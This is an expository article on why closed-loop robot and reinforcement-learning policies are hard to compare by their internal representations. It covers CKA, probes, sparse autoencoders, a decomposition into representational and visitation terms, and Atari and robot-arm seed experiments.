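# Why closed-loop policies make it hard to compare internal representations across models

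## What is being compared when two control policies are said to have similar representations?

A control policy decides what a machine does at each moment. In current robotics, it is usually a neural network that turns camera images and sensor readings into motor commands. Interpretability researchers study the activations inside the network, and often want to know whether two networks that do the same job also do it the same way internally. When they report that two policies have "similar representations", they have run both networks on a set of inputs, taken the activations from one layer of each, and scored how similar those activations are. The inputs cause most of the difficulty, because a policy's own actions affect which inputs it receives next.

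### The policy and its loop

A robot arm on a table might have to pick up a wooden block. Its policy is a network that maps observations, and sometimes a memory of past ones, to actions. An observation is whatever the sensors deliver at one moment. The actions here are small joint movements plus a command to open or close the gripper, the two-fingered hand at the end of the arm. *π0* (2024) introduced a policy of the same name that is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. Each of its observations consists of two or three camera images, an instruction in words and the angles of the arm's joints, and its output is a chunk of 50 future actions.

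The state is the whole physical situation, including the arm's pose, the block's position, and whether the fingers touch the block. An observation can leave out part of the state. For example, if the gripper hides the block from every camera, the block's position is missing from the images but is still part of the state.

A policy runs in closed loop when its actions determine its next observations. If the first image shows a block 20 centimetres ahead and the policy commands a move forward, the second image shows the block nearer. A move to the left would have produced a different second image. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes this as a feedback loop in which the robot's actions shape the sensory data that guides its later decisions. Small differences are enough to change that data. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026),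 a slightly misaligned grasp can lead to observations that appeared nowhere in the training data. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints of π0, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training, and found that their observations in closed loop differed after just a few frames.

A rollout is one closed-loop run of a policy, with the states, observations and actions recorded. An image classifier has no equivalent, because its test set contains the same images in the same order whatever labels it assigns. Two classifiers can therefore be tested on the same images without special arrangement.

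### The visitation distribution

Where a policy goes when it runs has a standard mathematical description, the visitation distribution:

d_π(s) = (1/T) Σ_t P(s_t = s | π)

Here π is the policy, s is a state, T is the number of steps in a rollout, and s_t is the state at step t. P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that the arm is in state s at step t, given that π chose all the earlier actions. The sum and the factor 1/T average these probabilities over steps 1 to T, so the values of d_π over all states add up to 1. For positions that vary continuously, a probability density replaces the probability.

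Suppose the arm's situation falls into four coarse states and a rollout lasts ten steps: four spent reaching, three hovering above the block, one closing the gripper and two lifting. If every rollout goes like this, d_π is 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. If the block starts in a random place each time, the shares vary from run to run, and an experimenter usually has to estimate d_π by counting states over many rollouts. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) use this time-averaged distribution and treat the physics of the environment as unknown and too complex to calculate with, so they can sample d_π only by executing π.

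The state distribution d_π matters for internal activations as well as for behaviour. Ross and colleagues write the total cost of a rollout as T times the average cost under d_π, and the same arithmetic applies to anything that depends only on the current state. If a neuron is active only when the gripper is above the block, its average activation over rollouts depends on how long the policy hovers there. A policy that hovers longer would produce a higher average even if its neuron were identical. The distribution leaves out the order of states, so it shows how often the arm hovers but not whether it does so before or after a failed grasp.

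### A layer as a function of its input

Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activations. The layer's representation is the function from inputs to activations. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, this function maps an observation to a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Researchers can't write this function down in a useful form, so they sample it by feeding the network n inputs and stacking the resulting activations into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron.

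Researchers have to make some choices before building the matrix. A VLA produces a separate activation vector for each token, where a token is a patch of the image, a piece of the instruction or a part of the coming action. Ruiz and colleagues averaged these vectors to get one per camera frame. They also had to decide what counts as the input, because π0 generates its actions by refining random noise over ten steps, and after the first step the input to the action module depends on what the network has just predicted. They therefore recorded activations only at the first step and used the same noise for every checkpoint.

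With two such matrices in hand, the obvious move would be to compare neuron 1 with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on. This fails because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Swap two neurons within a layer, carry their incoming and outgoing connections along, and the network computes exactly what it did before. Training from a different random start can put the same function under any numbering. (Checkpoints from a single training run are a partial exception, since they inherit their neurons in the same order.)

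Renumbering neurons would not fix every mismatch between networks. A layer can represent more quantities than it has neurons by giving each quantity a direction across many neurons, which is called superposition. A neuron then carries parts of several quantities, and its best match in another network may carry a different mixture. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) cites an earlier attempt by Wang et al. to find groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other's activations through linear combinations. In intermediate layers, the largest matching groups were very small.

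### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues avoided matching altogether. Their method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), gives a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same set of inputs. Call the two activation matrices X and Y, and subtract from each column its mean, so that only variation across the inputs remains. The linear version of the score is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

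where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. Each entry of YᵀX pairs one neuron from the first network with one from the second, multiplies their activations input by input and adds up the products. The entry is large when the two neurons rise and fall together. The numerator squares and adds these entries over every possible pair of neurons, which is why no one has to decide which neuron belongs with which. ‖XᵀX‖ measures the first network's variation against itself in the same way, and ‖YᵀY‖ does so for the second. Dividing by both removes the overall scale and keeps the score at or below 1.

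In a simple example, each network's layer has one neuron, and three frames show the block far away, near, and in the grip. The first network's neuron has centred activations −1, 0, 1 and the second network's has −10, 0, 10. The products of the paired activations sum to 20, so the numerator is 20² = 400. The denominator is 2 × 200 = 400, and the score is 1 despite the tenfold difference in size. If the second network's neuron responded only to the middle frame, with centred activations −1, 2, −1, the products would cancel and the score would be 0.

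The formula can also be read as a comparison of two tables, which Kornblith and colleagues treat as the central idea. Each network's table records how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, such as frames 3 and 17. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. Renumbering the neurons or rotating the activation space leaves the tables, and therefore the score, unchanged. The tables must also list the same inputs in the same order. This requirement, called row pairing, means that row i of X and row i of Y must come from the same input, since, as *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) points out, the score is a sum over paired rows.

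Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity score that ignores every invertible linear change, including stretching some directions more than others, becomes useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because it can then give every representation the same result. As a sanity check, they also trained ten identical convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from different random starts, and tested whether each layer's best match in another network was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the older methods based on canonical correlation between 1.4% and 15.1%. But on transformers, the architecture behind most VLAs, all the methods did reasonably well.

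Two networks can have a CKA score close to 1 and still differ in a direction of small variance, because the score weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it. In the arm's policy, the signal that the fingers have touched the block might lie along such a direction, and it could decide the next action. The structure of the inputs can also raise the score. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a score of about 0.99 for the first layers of two networks whose weights had been scrambled with random noise.

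### Linear probes

CKA compares whole layers but does not identify what they have in common. A linear probe tests for a specific quantity that the researcher chooses, such as the position of the block. The researcher records the policy's activations along with the true position, then fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict the position, leaving the policy unchanged. The usual score is R², measured on frames not used in the fit. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the mean position, and negative for worse ones.

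Ruiz and colleagues probed π0 for the positions of the robot's hand and the object it was handling. The hand's position is easier to decode because π0 receives the robot's joint state as an input. π0 isn't given the object's position and has to infer it from the images, so probing for it is a better test of what the network has extracted from them. If probes on two policies both predict the object's position well, then both probed layers make that position available in a simple form. The layers may still represent it in different directions, and the policies may not use it.

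### Feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding quantities that nobody has named in advance. It is a second, small network, trained to reconstruct a policy's activations from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time. This stock is the feature dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give the training objective for one activation vector x as

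‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i α_i

where x̂ is the reconstruction and α_i, which is never negative, is the strength of feature i. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises features for being on, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. The hope is that each feature then follows one quantity, because a quantity such as "block in the grip" is present in some frames and absent from the rest. As an example of the sizes involved, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes a dictionary of 2,048 features with at most 64 active at once, which its authors trained on activations from 500 rollouts.

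The features are unnamed at first. Ahmed and colleagues gave a feature a name such as "gripper closing next" only if that description was true nearly every time the feature was on, and kept the name only if it still held on episodes they had set aside. To check whether the policy acts through a feature, they fixed it at a high value while the robot ran. For twelve of fourteen motion features in OpenVLA, another VLA, this raised the share of steps in which the arm made the named motion from between 0 and 0.25 to at least 0.92. That is stronger evidence than a probe gives, but it concerns one policy at a time. There is no reason to expect feature 312 in one policy's dictionary to correspond to feature 312 in another's, so a comparison has to pair features by some further test, such as whether they are on for the same inputs.

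### Why researchers compare policies at all

Interpreting a network is slow work, and the result is more valuable if it also applies to other networks. Ahmed and colleagues used their named features to build an alarm for failing grasps, but they fitted the dictionary to the activations of the same policy that the alarm would monitor. Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same internal features. If it holds, another laboratory that trains its own policy for the same arm can expect to find a "gripper closing next" feature there too. Researchers test the claim by varying the seed (the random number that sets a network's initial weights) or the architecture (the plan of its layers and connections).

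Results outside robotics are mixed. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks trained on the same two tasks from different seeds had CKA scores of at least 0.89, and similarity across seeds rose with the number of tasks. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that representations cluster by architecture on each of three simple tasks, under both CKA and one of the older correlation methods.

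Researchers disagree about whether features in robot policies carry over from one episode to the next, even within a single network. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and co-workers classed at most one in ten SAE features as general, and fewer than one in two hundred in OpenVLA, with most of the others firing on a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to averaging all of a frame's tokens before fitting the SAE, and they find many general features when they fit each token separately. If Swann and co-workers are right, different policies may share few features, since a feature tied to a few scenes is unlikely to recur in a network that never encountered those scenes. Testing whether features recur across two policies requires activations from both. These are easiest to collect from each policy's own rollouts, but then differences in what the networks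 compute are mixed with differences in where the two arms have been.

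## Why does comparing policies on their own rollouts mix two differences?

Suppose a researcher runs two block-lifting policies, A and B, and finds that a feature for "gripper above the block" is on average five times as active in A as in B. Network A might respond more strongly whenever the gripper is above the block, A's arm might spend more time there, or both. The researcher can't tell which from the averages, because both the networks and the states they ran on were different.

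### Splitting the difference

Any number computed from activations depends on the network and on its inputs. Write M(N, d) for such a number, where N is the network and d is the distribution of states on which the researcher runs it. M could be a feature's average activation, the R² of a linear probe, or the share of frames in which a feature is on. When each policy runs in closed loop, A supplies the states d_A and B supplies the states d_B, so the researcher measures

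M(A, d_A) − M(B, d_B)

Here the network and the states change together. To pull them apart, the researcher needs a third number, M(B, d_A), which comes from running network B on the states that policy A visited. Subtracting this number and adding it back leaves the total unchanged:

M(A, d_A) − M(B, d_B) = [M(A, d_A) − M(B, d_A)] + [M(B, d_A) − M(B, d_B)]

The first bracket is the representational term because only the network differs within it, and the second is the visitation term because only the states differ. The derivation uses only addition and subtraction, so it holds for any M, including ones that aren't averages.

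Some invented numbers show how it works. Policy A divides its steps as in the earlier example: 0.4 reaching, 0.3 hovering, 0.1 closing the gripper and 0.2 lifting. Policy B hovers for only 0.1 of its steps and lifts for 0.4. The researcher has found a feature in both networks that is on only during hovering, and has put its strength on a common scale. The strength is 10 in network A and 6 in network B. The average activation is this strength times the share of steps spent hovering, which gives four values:

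| | On A's states | On B's states |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Network B | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The two policies' own rollouts give 3.0 and 0.6, a difference of 2.4. The representational term is 3.0 − 1.8 = 1.2 and the visitation term is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, so each accounts for half of the difference.

The terms can also cancel. If a policy C hovers for 0.1 of its steps, like B, but its feature has a strength of 30, its average over its own rollouts is 3.0, the same as A's. The representational term is 3.0 − 9.0 = −6.0 and the visitation term is +6.0, so comparing only the averages would show no difference, although C's feature is three times as strong as A's on every hovering frame.

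In the opposite case, two policies share a frozen vision encoder and differ only in the module that produces actions. At the encoder's output, the representational term is exactly zero for any choice of M and states. Any difference that appears there on the policies' own rollouts comes from visitation, plus the small sampling noise that also appears between two batches of rollouts from a single policy.

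### The split depends on the order

The derivation went through M(B, d_A), but it could equally have gone through M(A, d_B), network A running on the states that policy B visited:

M(A, d_A) − M(B, d_B) = [M(A, d_B) − M(B, d_B)] + [M(A, d_A) − M(A, d_B)]

Now the representational term is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the visitation term is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. The total is still 2.4, but visitation accounts for five sixths of it instead of half.

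The reason is that the two networks differ only during hovering. Their gap of 4 counts for more on A's states, where hovering takes up 0.3 of the steps, than on B's, where it takes up 0.1. The two versions of the representational term therefore differ by 4 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.8. For any average activation this discrepancy is

Σ_s [a(s) − b(s)] · [d_A(s) − d_B(s)]

where a(s) and b(s) are the average activations of the two networks in state s. Statisticians call this an interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* takes up a decomposition by VanderWeele and rewrites its interaction between exposure and mediator in a form that needs only the four values in the table: 3.0 − 1.8 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.8. In that form it also works when M isn't an average.

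For average activations, the interaction is zero if the two policies visit the same states equally often, or if the gap between the networks is the same in every state. A feature that responds to only some states will rarely meet the second condition. There is reason to expect a sizeable interaction in control networks in particular, because a policy computes its actions from its activations. Two networks that process hovering differently may well hover for different lengths of time. Their activations then differ most in the states where their visits differ most.

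Demographers have dealt with this problem since 1955, when the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two populations' death rates. A population with more old people can have a higher death rate even if the risk at every age is the same. In the robot example, states play the part of ages and the activation in each state plays the part of the death rate at each age. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, explain, Kitagawa's two-part version weights each difference by the average of the two groups. A three-part version reports the interaction separately. Applied to the robots, the two-part version gives

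| How the total of 2.4 is split | Representational term | Visitation term |
|---|---|---|
| Networks compared on A's states | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Networks compared on B's states | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Kitagawa's average | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The average treats both policies alike by splitting the interaction equally between the two terms, so a reader can't tell from 0.8 and 1.6 that there was an interaction. Reporting all four crossed values would reveal it.

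Medical researchers use the same two splits, but theirs are much harder to measure. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* (Coffman, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that the split requires the outcome a person would have had with an exposure, but with some intermediate variable, such as diet, at the value it would have taken without the exposure. Nobody can observe that outcome, so researchers have to estimate it under assumptions. With policies, an experimenter can record A's observations and feed them to network B. If B has a memory, it also needs the earlier frames of the recording, because its input is then the history. The remedy of shared evaluation states depends on being able to feed one policy's observations to another.

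### From the seed to the activations

The arithmetic describes how much of the difference goes with the network and how much with the states. It doesn't explain why the states differ. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies a later extension of Kitagawa's method to gaps between social groups, points out that this kind of decomposition assumes no causal order among the variables. For policies, though, the order is known:

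seed or architecture → weights → actions → states → activations

The seed, architecture and training data determine the weights. The rest of the chain is the closed loop, which repeats at every step of the rollout because the activations produce the next action.

The weights also affect the activations directly, since two networks can respond differently to the same frame. The representational term measures this direct effect, and the visitation term measures the indirect effect through actions and states.

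In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy learns from the rewards it collects in its own rollouts, so the states it visits also affect its weights. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies one possible effect of this feedback. Features in superposition overlap, and the harm from an overlap depends on how often the features are active together. A policy can change how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs alone, and this can change which features are best to overlap. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, conclude that agreement between RL agents trained from different seeds can depend on the policies that the training runs reach. A policy that imitates a fixed set of demonstrations has no such feedback during training, because its own actions don't affect its training data.

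Differences of this sort end up in the weights, so they count towards the representational term. A large representational term therefore means that the networks differ even when both run on the same states, though that difference may still come from the states each policy visited during training.

### Mediator or confounder?

Saying that visitation "confounds" a comparison of two policies uses the word more loosely than epidemiology does. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) defines a confounder as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. Age, for example, affects both the risk of Alzheimer's disease and the risk of death, so it confounds the effect of one on the other. A mediator lies on the path between the exposure and the outcome. The paper's example is diet, which may carry part of the effect of income and social position on heart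 disease.

By these definitions, visitation is a mediator. The choice of seed or architecture (the exposure) affects which states the policy visits, and those states affect its activations (the outcome). Schuler and colleagues warn that statistical analysis generally can't show whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder, so researchers have to decide from their knowledge of the subject. Here, researchers fixed the weights before the rollout began, which supports treating visitation as a mediator.

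A comparison of policies can also have true confounders. Suppose one laboratory trains a policy with one architecture and tests it under bright lamps, while another uses a different architecture and tests in a dim room. The laboratory then affects both the architecture and the camera images. Testing both policies in the same room removes this confounder, but their arms will still go to different places.

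Whether a researcher should hold the states fixed depends on the question. Suppose a team has built an alarm that goes off when a certain feature is strong, and wants to know whether it will go off as often after retraining the policy from a new seed. The new policy will run in closed loop, so the states it visits are part of the answer. The relevant number is the full difference, M(A, d_A) − M(B, d_B), and the policies' own rollouts are the right data. (Epidemiologists call this a total effect.)

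Holding the states fixed would give the wrong answer to that question, and the error could go in any direction. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated data on education and breast cancer, in which education reduces smoking, smoking raises the risk of cancer, and education also raises the risk by other routes. In total, higher education raises the risk by 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking, the mediator, changes the estimate to 13 points. Policies A and C above are a more extreme case, because their average activations are identical in operation but differ by 6 when the states are held fixed.

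A claim of universality, by contrast, is about whether separately trained networks compute the same thing from the same input. This concerns the direct path, so testing it requires the representational term. Visitation is a nuisance here, and a comparison that lets it vary along with the network can fairly be called "confounded". The word can even be strictly correct, for example when the question is about an early layer. The seed sets the weights of that layer and also the weights of later layers, which help to choose the actions and so affect the states. The seed is therefore a common cause of the early layer's function and of the inputs on which the researcher measures it.

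Someone studying behaviour might want the visitation term itself, for example to measure how much of a drop in a "block in the grip" feature comes from the policy grasping less often.

### Other things called confounding

Cui and colleagues use the word for another effect, in which the structure of the inputs can raise a CKA score. If two images are alike, most networks will give them similar activations. This effect remains even when both networks run on the same inputs.

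*Bad Habits* (2023) and *Breaking Habits* (2025) use "policy confounding" for something that can happen while a single network learns. In an example from the second paper, an agent's own habits ensure that it is carrying a key whenever it reaches location 6. The network can then stop keeping track of the key, because the location gives the same information. Formally, a policy π confounds a state representation Φ if, for some state s and action a,

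R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. R^π is the reward to expect. On the left, the expectation covers the states that π really visits. On the right, "do" means setting the variables in Φ to their values and considering every state that shares them, whether or not π ever visits it. At location 6, the left side includes only states with the key, and the right side also includes states without it.

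Policy confounding limits what the representational term can reveal. Suppose network A encodes whether the agent has the key and network B encodes the agent's location. If the agent has the key at location 6 and nowhere else in the rollouts, having the key always coincides with being at location 6, and the networks may look the same. Their activations could differ if the experimenter puts the agent at location 6 without the key. A representational term of zero on d_A is therefore evidence that the networks represent the states A visits in the same way, but not that they would do so for other states.

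### Fixed inputs, and text that a model wrote itself

Researchers developed most methods for comparing representations in fields where the visitation term is zero by construction. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys these methods and defines a representational similarity measure as a score for two activation matrices computed from the same fixed inputs. For image classifiers, these inputs are usually a test set of photographs. If both networks run on a distribution d that neither influences, the measured difference is M(A, d) − M(B, d), which has no visitation term. The definition does not cover two policies compared on their own rollouts.

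The choice of inputs still matters in these fields. Klabunde and colleagues describe a finding by Brown et al. that CKA scores changed significantly when the inputs came from a different data distribution. They also describe a finding by Jones et al. that resembles the problem of the key. Hair and eyes occur together in photographs of faces, so a network that uses only the hair and one that uses only the eyes can get a high CKA score. When Jones et al. generated images in which such features did not occur together, the similarity dropped sharply. But the researcher chooses the images in such studies and can give both networks the same ones.

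Language models are also usually compared on fixed inputs. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) measured CKA between language models on datasets including WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles, and MATH, which contains competition problems. It found that pairs of models with more similar representations got better results in cooperative games. Although the games were interactive, the similarity scores came from text that didn't depend on how the models played.

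A language model reading a fixed text predicts each next word, but its predictions don't change what it reads. When the model generates text, each word it picks becomes part of its input for the next one, forming a closed loop. Two models might receive the same maths problem, and one might start by factoring the equation while the other guesses an answer and checks it. Once they write different words, their activations come from different inputs. If the second model's features for checking are more active on average, the cause could be that it represents checking differently or that it wrote more lines of checking.

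The two-term split applies here too, with the text so far in place of the state. To get M(B, d_A), a researcher would have model B read the answers that model A wrote. Ruiz and colleagues faced a similar loop inside a single decision of π0, so they compared the action module only at the first of its ten refinement steps. Activations at this step are closer to noise, so they interpreted them with caution.

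## How different are the states that separately trained policies visit, and does this change what they learn?

If two policies trained for the same task visited the same states equally often, the visitation term would be zero and comparing them on their own rollouts would cause no problem. Some pairs come close to this, but others have almost no states in common, even when they get the same score.

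### Five agents in each of eight Atari games

The most direct measurements come from a 2025 experiment with Atari video games. For each of eight games, researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, to train five agents that differed only in their random seeds. After training, they ran each agent for 30 episodes and recorded the frames it received.

Two agents will rarely see exactly the same frame, so the researchers grouped similar ones. For each game, they took 5,000 random frames from each agent, compressed every frame to 50 numbers, and sorted the frames of all five agents into 100 clusters. The share of an agent's frames in each cluster is a coarse estimate of its visitation distribution. They then compared every pair of agents by total variation distance:

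TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_c |p(c) − q(c)|

Here p(c) and q(c) are the shares of the two agents' frames that fall in cluster c. The distance is 0 if p(c) = q(c) for every cluster and 1 if no cluster contains frames from both agents. One minus the distance is the overlap between the two distributions. The block-lifting policies A and B from earlier differ by 0.2 in the share of time they spend hovering and by 0.2 in the share they spend lifting, so their distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 and their overlap is 80%.

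In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, most pairs of agents were less than 0.1 apart. In Qbert, two agents that both reached the top score were 0.831 apart, so their distributions had only 17% in common. The researchers repeated the analysis with 50 and 200 clusters. With 50, the ten pairs of agents in each game had these distances:

| Game | Closest pair | Median pair | Farthest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
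| Freeway | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Enduro | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| KungFuMaster | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Pong | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Alien | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Qbert | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Breakout | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Boxing | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The Freeway distances are so small that they may not reflect any difference between the agents. Two random samples of 5,000 frames from the same distribution, spread evenly over 50 clusters, would differ by about 0.06 by chance.

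In KungFuMaster and Pong, the large distances come from one agent in each game. The weakest KungFuMaster agent scored 3,600, against 37,453 for the best. It was at least 0.69 from each of the other four, which were within 0.22 of one another. Pong's outlier was at least 0.57 from the rest, although the researchers describe the Pong scores as consistent. They conclude that games with a wide spread of scores also have a wide spread of visited states. That holds for most of the games but not for Pong, so similar scores don't guarantee similar states.

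The same pattern is clearer in Qbert, where three agents reached the top score. With 50 clusters, the first and third were 0.03 apart, no more than sampling noise would produce, while the second was 0.74 from both. An experimenter who happened to compare only the first and third seeds would find almost no visitation problem in this game.

The exact distances depend on the clustering. The closest pair in Boxing was 0.15 apart with 50 clusters and 0.32 apart with 200, because finer clusters can separate frames that coarser ones group together. The clusters also reflect how similar the frames look, which can differ from how similar they are for playing the game. In Breakout, for example, the ball covers only a few pixels, but its position largely determines what the player should do next. Still, the contrast between the games at the two ends of the table holds for all three numbers of clusters,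 and also for the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between distributions that doesn't use clusters.

The researchers attribute the contrast to differences between the games. Freeway rewards moving up and little else, so every successful agent plays in much the same way. In Boxing, one agent might learn to rush its opponent and another to wait and counter-punch. Breakout agents that learn to send the ball through a tunnel behind the wall reach a phase of the game that the others never see. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, experimenters can't apply a distance measured in one task to another.

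### Four seeds on a robot arm

Comparable measurements for robots are harder to find, but one experiment found a large difference between seeds. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of policy to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red balls. The policies controlled an SO-101, an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars, and learned by imitating demonstrations that a person recorded by steering the arm.

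One of the four was SmolVLA, a compact VLA. Cowling trained it from four seeds on the same 200 demonstrations and ran each trained policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls. The arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of the ten episodes for the four seeds, respectively. In those episodes the commands stayed close to the starting pose, so the motors weren't at fault.

These policies started out more alike than the Atari agents did, because SmolVLA comes pretrained and the seed affected only the order of the training examples and the random noise in training. When the arm doesn't move, the policy keeps receiving nearly the same images, so its actions are unlikely to change. A failed episode lasts the full 30 seconds, so the policy that froze eight times out of ten spent at least 80% of its running time near the starting pose.

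In episodes where the arm started, the four policies succeeded in 1 of 2, 3 of 3, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10. Cowling could not distinguish these results from equal success rates. The fourth policy picked up the ball more often, so a feature for "ball in the gripper" would have a higher average activation in its rollouts even if the feature were identical in all four policies.

The freezing probably comes partly from the demonstrations, which begin with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moves. SmolVLA predicts about 1.6 seconds of actions at a time, so in the first frames of most demonstrations the correct prediction is to stay still. Policies trained from different seeds may learn this to different degrees. But another VLA, π0.5, predicts equally far ahead and never froze, so this can't be the whole explanation.

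Each seed was tested in only ten episodes, so the counts are rough. When Cowling tested twelve other checkpoints twice, the number of successes changed by 2 out of 10 on average. Failures to start ranged from 0 to 8 across seeds, which is well beyond that variation (p = 0.001), though Cowling ran many such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. No seed was reliably better at starting across all dataset sizes. The effect also depends on the type of policy, since π0.5 and ACT, a smaller network trained from scratch, started in all 610 of their episodes.

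### How small differences in action add up

Freezing is an extreme case. Two policies can also agree on almost every action and still drift apart.

Ross and colleagues state a well-known bound on this effect for imitation learning. An expert policy π* supplies the demonstrations, and a learner π tries to copy it. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. If every step costs between 0 and 1, the learner's total expected cost J(π) over T steps satisfies

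J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

To see why, suppose the expert and the learner start in the same state and face the same random outcomes in the environment. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they first disagree at step i is at most ε_i, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step. These probabilities sum to at most Tε over all steps. After the first disagreement, the learner may reach a state that no demonstration covered, where its behavior is unknown. The worst case is an extra cost of 1 in each remaining step, and there are at most T of these. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound of T²ε.

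An image classifier with an error rate of 0.1% makes half a mistake on average over 500 images, but for a policy with the same error rate over 500 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 250 out of a possible 500.

The same argument limits how far apart two visitation distributions can be. Let A take the place of the expert and B that of the learner, and suppose they disagree at the same rate ε in every step on A's states. By step t, the chance that they have already disagreed is at most (t − 1)ε. Averaging this over the rollout gives

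TV(d_A, d_B) ≤ ε(T − 1)/2

With 500 steps and a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the distance is at most 0.25. With a rate of 1%, the bound rises to about 2.5, which no longer rules out complete separation because a total variation distance can't exceed 1. Cowling's demonstrations averaged 514 frames, so 500 steps is a realistic length for a simple task. But T counts decisions, and ACT executes 100 actions per decision. It therefore makes only about five decisions in an episode of that length, though each one determines more than three seconds of movement.

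Both bounds make two assumptions that matter for robots. The first is that two actions are either the same or different. The joint commands of two arms will almost never match exactly, so a researcher has to choose a tolerance and show that differences within it are harmless. The second is that a policy never recovers from an error. If the gripper is a centimetre off course, a policy may correct it in the next few frames, or it may knock the ball off the table. Ross and colleagues also give a bound for cases where recovery is possible. If a single wrong action never adds more than u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε, with ε now measured on the learner's own states. This bound grows in proportion to T, so many tasks will stay far below the T² bound.

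In Cowling's experiment, two policies trained on the same 100 demonstrations with different random seeds differed in how well they recovered from a missed grasp. Both used Diffusion Policy, which generates a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise. Both nearly always missed the ball with their first grasp, but one went on to reach it in 7 of 10 episodes and the other in only 2 of 20.

### Different experience, different networks

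In RL, the states a policy visits during training also affect its weights. Feeding the same recorded frames to two trained policies can't remove that effect.

The Atari researchers looked for such lasting differences by feeding each agent's recorded frames to the networks of the other four agents in the same game. PPO trains two networks per agent, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward, and the researchers tested both. In the notation used earlier, they measured M(B, d_A) for every pair, calculating M from the networks' outputs.

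In Freeway and Enduro, the agents' networks were nearly interchangeable. In Boxing, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two actors' action probabilities was often above 5. If one agent is certain of its action, a divergence of 5 means the other gives that action a probability of e⁻⁵, less than 1%. The critics in Qbert also disagreed strongly. Because the networks were compared on the same frames, these differences show that agents with different experience had learned different functions.

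But most of the frames from one Boxing agent were unlike any the other agents had encountered, so those agents' networks had to extrapolate. Large disagreements on those frames don't show whether the networks also differ on frames that both agents encountered. The test also covered only the outputs, and two networks can have similar hidden layers but choose different actions from them.

The researchers then tested whether the differences came from the random initial weights. In four of the games, they trained five new agents from identical weights, so only chance in the agents' actions and the game's responses could make them differ. Freeway agents again ended up alike. Scores still ranged from 91 to 100 in Boxing and from 800 to 4,050 in Qbert. In both games, the agents again differed in the states they visited and in their networks' outputs. Chance events during training are therefore enough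 to produce different policies. The researchers suggest that an agent enters one part of the game by chance early in training, and its critic becomes more accurate there, which makes the agent more likely to return.

### Two networks, one stream of data

The opposite experiment gives two networks different initial weights and exactly the same experience, with only one network choosing the actions. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) call this tandem learning in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input. Only one animal controlled their movements, and only that one learned to see adequately.

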